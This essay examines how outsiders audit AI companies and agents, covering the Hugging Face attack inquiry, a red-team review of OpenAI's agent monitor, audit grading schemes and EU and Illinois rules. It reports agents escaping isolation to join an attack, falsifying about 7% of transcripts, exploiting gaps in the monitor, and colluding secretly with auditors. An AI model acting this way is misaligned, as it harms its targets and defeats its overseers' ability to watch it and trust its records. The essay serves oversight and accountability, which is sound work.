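*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on the inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face. During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the other exercise, a review of the system that OpenAI uses to watch its internal agents for misbehaviour.

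| | Inquiry into the Hugging Face incident | Review of OpenAI's monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Time at OpenAI | Six days over three visits, 29 July to 16 August | Three weeks, 21 July to 11 August |
| Testers | Two from METR, one from Redwood | One from METR, one from Redwood |
| Main evidence | Messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied | Internal code, documentation and the monitor's settings |
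| Staff interviewed | Nine | About a dozen |
| Published result | Detailed report, 26 August | Brief account of a 61-page private report, 22 October |

OpenAI chose the period the incident inquiry covered, from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and the testers agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how well it had investigated. Readers therefore can't judge from the report whether OpenAI's security is adequate.

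The testers couldn't take data directly from OpenAI's systems, so they asked OpenAI for it, and OpenAI supplied it. They also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted.

For the first two visits, the testers had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how intruders behaved, but not what share of the agents became intruders. When the testers pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The testers verified that the final data covered the vast majority of the relevant activity. If the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned, it would have relied on the narrower selection.

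The testers still had to rely on OpenAI for some facts. OpenAI said it chose the starting date because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, but checking this was outside the inquiry's scope. The company also said it didn't have enough time or computing budget to recover the exact time of every action, so the testers reconstructed the times and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

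METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. The testers needed this because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the agents under investigation were copies of the same model. An outsider without free credits would have had to raise that money or read much less.

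### Who could redact the findings?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report on the Hugging Face incident, except the inquiry's general scope and terms. It limited the public report to 30 quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private report had more than 100. But the testers could state whether important information was missing, and they wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report noted.

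The testers in the monitoring review had deeper access but faced stricter limits on what they could tell the public. METR agreed in advance to publish only a short, high-level account. OpenAI could redact anything it considered confidential or sensitive "in its sole discretion", according to METR's post, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). METR had no independent right to describe the redactions. The leaders of METR and Redwood received a redacted version of 38 pages.

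OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The review also covered only the system on and before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. Customers therefore can't conclude that the new system works, only that the old one had flaws worth fixing.

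METR still thinks this access was worth having. After the Anthropic pilot, it argued that attacks by outside researchers help find vulnerabilities and develop good practices for embedded testers. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI's willingness to share more data greatly strengthened their report, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. The results support much of this. In both monitoring exercises, the testers found flaws they describe as new, and nobody could have looked for most of them through an ordinary interface to a model.

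Wijk and colleagues also disclose that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. They stand by their conclusions. But testers who need a company's invitation have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even when it doesn't pay them.

### GovAI's proposals and the companies' worries

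Charnock, Williams and their colleagues, several of them at the research organisation GovAI, published their recommendations in September 2026. They propose that the most advanced AI companies start hosting embedded assessments now, and that these cover at least

- how the company monitors its internal agents;
- the security controls and permissions that limit those agents;
- whether the models behave as their developers intend.

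Charnock and colleagues want testers to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A company that refused a request for more information would have to give the tester a specific reason. It could redact sensitive information under narrow rules, but not a finding that was merely embarrassing. The tester would tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions.

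They also recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Suppose the purchasing agent's vendor makes a change that matters to security once every 60 days on average, at random. The chance of going 90 days without such a change is about 22%, so a yearly visit would leave customers with outdated results for most of the year.

Finally, a senior employee would be accountable for the company's response, and the company would publish a plan for fixing what the testers found. Testers could take serious or unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body. As the practice matures, the most serious unresolved problems would go to a government body.

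Companies worry most about losing secrets. The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear embedded testers could take proprietary information to rivals. A tester might also see a secret by accident, such as a new training method on a whiteboard. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting testers, supervising them, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before joining a competitor. OpenAI took some of these precautions in the monitoring review. It had the testers escorted on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. Such controls can make an office visit safer than remote access to the same material.

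A company may also fear that testers will find misconduct, leading to lawsuits or bad publicity. An agreed procedure for redactions and legal demands can reduce the uncertainty, but it can't remove a company's wish to keep bad news private.

Disruption is easier to quantify. Standard contracts can save some time, as Charnock and colleagues suggest, but a large AI company can absorb the remaining cost more easily than the vendor of the purchasing agent can. At a made-up rate of $15,000 per person per month, a team of six skilled workers would cost $360,000 over four months. That is tolerable for a $10 million contract but exceeds the entire value of a $200,000 one. A smaller vendor might instead host one tester for a week, with access to the live settings and the engineers who maintain them.

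### What became of the promises

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded testers whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised outside testers access similar to an employee's. Both companies have since acted on these promises, to different degrees.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded testers should see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results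 of its risk assessments. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. All this is Anthropic's own description, and METR's reports will be better evidence of how much the team could see.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings during training. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to technical help than to an audit, though Goodfire will also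 publish what it learns.

Apollo's terms show how closely its access resembles an employee's. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, they may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and may talk only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although Apollo can suggest candidates. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to hide data because it is unfavourable.

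Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect those conclusions. It can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. These terms are better for readers than those of the monitoring review, which gave METR no independent right to describe the redactions.

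Critics say the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). She argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack and is one of three safety employees the company later fired. He accused it of quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise".

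OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said testers can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks its partners are credible, but he agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

Judging by the published terms, the critics are right about the promise, since few employees need approval before talking to a colleague about their work. Whether the limits spoil the findings depends on what the tester is trying to learn. A tester can check whether the purchasing agent's sandbox has the live filter by reading two configuration files. But if the filter blocks so many real invoices that staff routinely turn it off, the tester may only find out from an engineer who isn't on any list of people to interview.

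### Why the owner's logs still matter

Even a tester who works inside the company and has access to the code usually learns about the past from the owner's logs. If OpenAI didn't record something in May, a tester who arrives in July can't observe it.

In its monitoring review, METR estimated that the monitor had probably missed about 10% of the internal coding-agent traffic it should have covered between May and July, but the estimate was very uncertain because OpenAI hadn't logged the necessary data. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's wider estimate that 75% to 94% of one large category of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. That figure excluded agents on a research service whose size METR couldn't determine. METR also couldn't check whether any agent had exploited the gaps it found, because its access was limited.

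The agents can damage the record too. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases they saw were small in scale, but they couldn't rule out having missed others. OpenAI may have handed over the transcripts in good faith, so checking whether the owner had edited them would not have revealed the falsified entries.

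A tester inside the company can check how complete the logs are while it is there. It could have the purchasing agent perform 50 harmless actions at times the tester chooses. The tester would keep its own list and check whether all 50 appear in the vendor's logs. If the logs randomly omitted 10% of actions, all 50 would appear about 0.5% of the time. If they omitted 1%, all 50 would appear 61% of the time, and the tester would need about 300 actions for a 95% chance of noticing the gap.

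The tester should also search the original log store itself instead of accepting a folder of selected files. A witnessed log can protect the entries from later editing. None of these measures can recover records of payments that the vendor's software failed to log last spring. For those, the tester needs records from someone else, such as the customer's bank.

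## How should a result from an owner-controlled sandbox be graded and reported?

Two firms could both call themselves independent testers of the purchasing agent, even if one works from logs that the vendor can edit and the other keeps its own record and compares it with the customer's bank statements. A customer who reads only the word "independent" can't tell the two tests apart.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes replacing that word with three grades, each from 0 to 3. The principal grade (*P*) depends on who controls the auditor. The substrate grade (*S*) depends on how much technology the auditor's AI tools share with the system under audit, because tools built on the same model tend to miss the same things. The evidence grade (*E*) depends on who could have altered the records without anyone noticing.

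| Grade | *P*: who controls the auditor | *S*: what the two sides share | *E*: what the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, instructions, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same company and reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, with a different model version | Logs that the provider controls |
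| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | At most a cloud service, with a different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records whose fingerprints an outsider holds |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and the auditor has its own route to the data | Records made inside an enclave, or calculations that come with a proof |

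The overall grade is the lowest of the three, *g* = min(*P*, *S*, *E*). For example, a regulator's auditor who ran the company's own model on the agent's account of its work would get (3, 0, 0), so the overall grade would be 0.

### Grading the purchasing agent's test

Suppose the vendor pays an outside firm to test the purchasing agent. The firm uses another company's model, run on the firm's own machines, to write attacks and sort transcripts. It decides whether each attack worked by reading logs that are stored on the vendor's server and that the vendor can edit. The test scores (2, 2, 1), so its overall grade is 1. If the vendor signs each log entry and gives an outside witness the log's fingerprint after every run, *E* and the overall grade both rise to 2.

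That improvement is easy to lose. *E* is the lowest grade among the records the conclusion depends on, so if the firm also relies on the mock bank's ledger, the vendor has to sign and deposit the ledger too. Ghanem and Al-Bander also cap *S* at 1 when either side won't disclose its technology. A vendor that refuses to name the model behind its agent therefore keeps the test at grade 1, however good the logs are. The firm would also get 1 on *S* if it ran its AI tools on the vendor's machines, because the two sides would then share hosting.

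The cap on *S* applies only to work that AI tools do, because a person who repeats a check by hand shares none of the agent's components. This distinction matters for large investigations such as the Hugging Face inquiry, where GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts that came partly from copies of itself. Any finding there that no human had rechecked would score low on *S*.

More AI reviewers help surprisingly little if they tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* reviewers have a pairwise correlation of *ρ* in what they miss, they provide as much information as

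*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three.

### What the model's figures mean

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the scheme with a similar agent, which matches invoices to orders and flags anything suspicious. They consider four faults the agent has missed: a prompt injection that stops it from flagging a problem, a duplicate invoice with altered payment details, an operator who rewrites the log, and secret cooperation between the agent and an AI auditor.

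The estimated chance that an audit finds and reports a given fault is the product of three numbers. *S* determines the chance that the auditor catches the fault, and *P* determines the chance that the auditor reports it. *E* determines the third number, which is 1 if the available records could reveal the fault and 0 if they couldn't. For the outside firm with different technology, the chance of catching an injection is 50.9% and the chance of reporting it is 90%, so the estimate is 45.8% when the records could reveal the injection.

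Their three main configurations are

- a monthly statement that the agent writes about its own work (A);
- an internal audit team that runs a second agent on the same model family and reads the provider's logs (B);
- an outside firm that uses another vendor's model and a fixed set of matching rules, with attested records (C).

The table also has two rows for the purchasing agent's test, one before the vendor provides witnessed logs and one after. The figures in the first of these rows come from the same formula.

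| Audit | (*P*, *S*, *E*) | Injection | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | (1, 0, 1) | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| C | (2, 3, 3) | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| Purchasing agent, editable logs | (2, 2, 1) | 45.8% | 45.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Purchasing agent, witnessed logs | (2, 2, 2) | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% | 45.8% |

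These percentages can't be taken as detection rates for real audits, because Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the inputs rather than measuring them, as they say repeatedly. For example, they assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds, and that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a cause it shares with the agent. When they varied those two assumptions over a plausible range, the 5.9% figure for internal audit ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. Configuration C's figure for injections falls from 77.3% to 45.8% if the fixed rules help only with the faults they were written to catch.

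The zeros are more reliable because they follow from the kind of evidence rather than a guessed percentage. An auditor who has only a log that the operator can rewrite can't tell from it whether it was rewritten. But the zeros still depend on which faults the model includes. None of the four faults requires attested records to detect, so in the model an *E* of 3 has no advantage over a 2. If the model also allowed for the provider fabricating entries before anyone takes their fingerprint, every test with an *E* of 2 or less would drop to zero in the worst case, including the purchasing agent's test with witnessed logs.

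### Is the lowest grade a fair summary?

A score of 2 for who pays the auditor and a score of 2 for who can edit the logs measure different things, so taking the lower of two such scores is questionable. If someone split one level of *P* into two, some overall grades would change even though the audits had not.

In the model, an audit with a higher overall grade can be less likely to find and report a fault. An internal team with different technology and attested records, (1, 3, 3), gets grade 1, yet it has at least a 51.6% chance of finding and reporting each of the four faults. The purchasing agent's test with witnessed logs gets grade 2, but its lowest chance for any fault is 45.8%. Another grade 1 audit, in which a regulator's auditor reads editable logs, has no chance of finding and reporting at least one of the faults. A customer who saw only the overall grade would treat the two grade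 1 audits as equals.

The best argument for using the lowest of the three grades is that someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weak point. An auditor under the vendor's control can sign anything, and edited logs can mislead an honest auditor. An average would let a prestigious auditor make up for worthless logs. Ghanem and Al-Bander found that averaging overrated the audit in 92.2% of the 64 possible grade combinations, compared with 26.6% for the lowest grade. Multiplying the grades overrated it in only 15.6% but underrated it in 34.4%, compared with 23.4% for the lowest grade.

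This comparison isn't a fully independent test, because the model multiplies its three factors. A zero for any of them produces a zero overall, so a rule based on the lowest grade was likely to do well. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that the minimum isn't the best predictor even within their model, and they keep it partly because it is easy to read. They require auditors to publish all three grades along with the overall one. That seems right, and customers should pay more attention to the three separate grades than to the overall grade. Printing "(2, 2, 1)" takes almost no effort, and the vendor can see from the 1 what to fix.

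It also matters who assigns the grades. Certisyn, a company that sells verification services, graded its own published records and gave itself a 2 for *P*. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that when a company grades itself at level 2, the grade is itself a level 0 claim.

### What the grades leave out

A record can be impossible to alter and still be incomplete. Certisyn's records include a register of public web addresses, and 74 of its readings stopped at 8,388,608 bytes, the most its software would read. The fingerprints of those readings were correct but covered only the beginning of each page. The record of the purchasing agent's test could also be incomplete, because Inspect's built-in sandboxes by default keep only the end of any very long output.

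Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to include three more statements: whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from, and what the auditor excluded and why. Without these statements, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part it observed. They keep this information separate from the grade because a record's completeness doesn't establish whether it is authentic.

Like attestation, the grades don't show whether the sandbox resembles real use, so a test could get (3, 3, 3) even if the sandbox lacked a mail connector. They also don't show whether the tester tried the right attacks, so a badly designed audit could still get a high grade.

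A tester could publish a fidelity grade alongside the three independence grades and, as Singh and colleagues propose, draw a conclusion no stronger than the weakest relevant evidence supports.

### How much does the tester assume about the owner's honesty?

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company can justify. Its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, differ mainly in how much dishonesty the auditor could detect.

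| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Main access | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Most of the company's statements | A few weeks or months of queries to several model versions, plus some internal information | Any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Months of work with some model internals, log samples, safety documents and staff interviews | Sophisticated fraud, or problems outside the sample |
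| AAL-3 | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Years of full access to models, staff and any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4 | Almost nothing about the company's good faith | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several separate audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

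A tester who accepts the vendor's description of its sandbox is working much like an AAL-1 auditor, who isn't expected to find gaps between what the company's documents describe and what the company does. A softened sandbox could therefore pass unnoticed. AAL-2 auditors check that the model they examine is the one in use, and they repeat some of the company's tests. These checks would catch a vendor that had been careless about the mail filter, and probably one that had published only its best results, but they might not catch one that had carefully hidden the gap between its documents and its practice.

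In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for the industry and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It said the two higher levels were not yet feasible, and guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

The levels suit large AI companies better than the purchasing agent's vendor. The paper estimates very roughly that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which is more than a $200,000 contract is worth. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more. A small vendor can still adopt the most useful part of the idea by having the tester list the vendor's statements that the tester accepted without checking.

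Giving the tester more access to the model doesn't raise the grade of the evidence. If the vendor can rewrite the logs, Ghanem and Al-Bander would give them a grade of 1, even if the tester could see every part of the model. A report therefore needs to state both the tester's access and the grade of the evidence.

### What the European rules cover

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time. In their paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues report that the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. It accepts three standards of access, which are best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods, but doesn't spell out what each requires. They propose three levels to fill the gap:

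- *AL1*: the evaluator can query the model, including versions without refusals, and learns its standing instructions, tools and permissions.
- *AL2*: the evaluator can also retrain the model on its own data, see the probabilities behind its answers, and learn non-public settings for its tools.
- *AL3*: the evaluator can also inspect and change the model's internal workings, see how the software around it is built, and read the company's full internal test reports.

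Charnock and colleagues propose these levels, which are not part of the Code, and acknowledge that people may read the Code differently. They designed the levels for dangerous-capability tests, where the model matters most. For a hijacking test, a tester would also need to know how the surrounding software works to build a faithful copy of the purchasing agent. That information comes only at AL3, but the tester might need no more than AL1 access to the model. The proposal allows for this because a company can offer different levels for different kinds of access. The levels don't specify who should run the test environment.

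The European Commission can also demand access itself under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It can ask for a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state during a test, and to have as much access as the provider's employees. The provider must ensure that technical limits do not materially impede the evaluation. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

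The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would track its tests, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed this rule because a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. Switching off the logging would also make planted controls much harder to recognise. But the provider's logs may then contain no record of the test, so the Commission's experts have to keep a good record themselves.

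Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, had also asked the Commission to tighten the draft's rules on experts. The final regulation requires each expert to declare any interests, and the Commission may dismiss an expert whose independence is in serious doubt. The Commission considers contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, whereas Uuk wanted declarations to go back three years. He also wanted the text to guarantee access to versions of the model without safeguards. The final article on access doesn't mention them, but it is worded broadly enough for the Commission to request them.

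An expert whom the Commission appoints and pays would get a 3 for *P*, and with access to the hosting infrastructure, that expert could check much of what an owner could otherwise hide. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to addressing the test environment. It gives the Commission access to the provider's infrastructure but doesn't specify where an evaluation must take place or who must control the environment. It applies to general-purpose AI models, so it wouldn't clearly cover the purchasing agent's mail connectors or mock bank.

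### Independent auditors in Illinois

Illinois requires AI developers to hire an independent auditor under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large developers, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as the first in the United States to require yearly independent audits.

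From January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to be audited if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and use more than a set amount of computing power to train models. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. This arrangement scores a 2 for *P* in Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme.

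The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, and its report must describe its methods and the information it reviewed. But the auditor assesses whether the developer complied with its legal duties, such as following its own published safety framework. The Act doesn't require the auditor to attack anything, and its audit provisions don't mention who controls a test environment or who can edit its logs. An auditor could satisfy the law by reviewing results from tests the developer ran in its own sandbox.

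The developer may also make the auditor read confidential material on its premises and forbid copying or removing it. The auditor should at least ask to take away a fingerprint of the logs so that it can detect later changes, but the Act doesn't give it a clear right to one.

The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. A developer that deliberately made a sandbox test easier to pass and then published the result could break this rule. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, so an honest mistake about a missing component would probably go unpunished. The vendor of an ordinary purchasing agent is too small for the audit duty, and the harm from a thief's fake invoice would fall far below the Act's threshold for a catastrophe, which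 is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Other rules have similar gaps. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it doesn't require the logs to reveal tampering. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, covers impartiality but not shared technology or the integrity of evidence. British guidance for public bodies, published in September 2026, suggests testing by people independent of the project team. A team could follow that guidance and still use testers who relied on the same model as the project, and logs that the operator could rewrite. Adding the three grades to such rules would be simple, and adding a line that names whoever controls the test environment would be even simpler.

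### A disclosure for the purchasing agent

A customer can ask for this information before a law requires it. The following disclosure describes an invented test in which the tester compared the vendor's sandbox with the live system before starting. The vendor corrected the mail filter but couldn't restore the missing connector in time.

| Item | What the tester discloses |
|---|---|
| Agent | The vendor supplied the agent and named the model behind it. The tester accepted the vendor's word that customers get the same model. |
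| Control of the sandbox | The vendor ran the model, the software around it, the filter, the mock mailbox, the mock bank and the network rules. |
| Control of the test | The tester wrote the attacks, kept them secret until each run, and scored the results from the mock bank's ledger. |
| Payment | The vendor chose and paid the tester. The fee did not depend on the result. |
| Records | The vendor kept the logs and the ledger, signed them, and gave the tester their fingerprints after every run. The tester also recorded everything it sent and received. |
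| Known differences from real use | The sandbox had five of the six live mail connectors. Its mailbox held three months of invented mail. Payments could not exceed $100, the default limit, which some customers raise. |
| Checks | The filter's fingerprint matched the live one. All 10 planted requests reached the agent. The scorer found no hijacking in 50 ordinary invoices. The network was closed where it should be before each batch. |
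| Checks not done | The tester did not repeat any attacks on a live system or return without notice. |
| Attempts | The tester planned 156 attacks. Six never ran because the mailbox server restarted, and the tester excluded them. |
| Result | The agent made the attacker's payment in 9 of 150 attempts, or 6%. |
| Independence | (2, 2, 2), grade 2. |
| Expiry | The result lapses when the vendor changes the model, its instructions, the filter or a connector. |

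This supports the fairly narrow claim that 6% of these attacks succeeded in the vendor's sandbox, with the live filter and five of the six connectors. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 11%. The six missing attacks don't change much, because even if all of them had succeeded, the rate would have been 15 in 156, or 9.6%.

The vendor shouldn't shorten this to "independent testers found that our agent resists 94% of attacks". That sentence doesn't mention the missing connector, the payment limit or the tester's choice of attacks, and it would suggest that the same rate holds in every customer's office. A fair one-sentence version would be: "In our own sandbox, which lacked one mail connector, an outside firm that we paid hijacked the agent in 9 of 150 attempts."

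A customer can then compare the disclosure with its own setup. If a third of its invoices arrive through the sixth connector, it should ask the tester to test that route, or keep the connector switched off until someone has tested it. If it plans to let the agent pay up to $50,000, it should ask for attacks at that limit, because neither the 6% nor the grade 2 covers such attacks.
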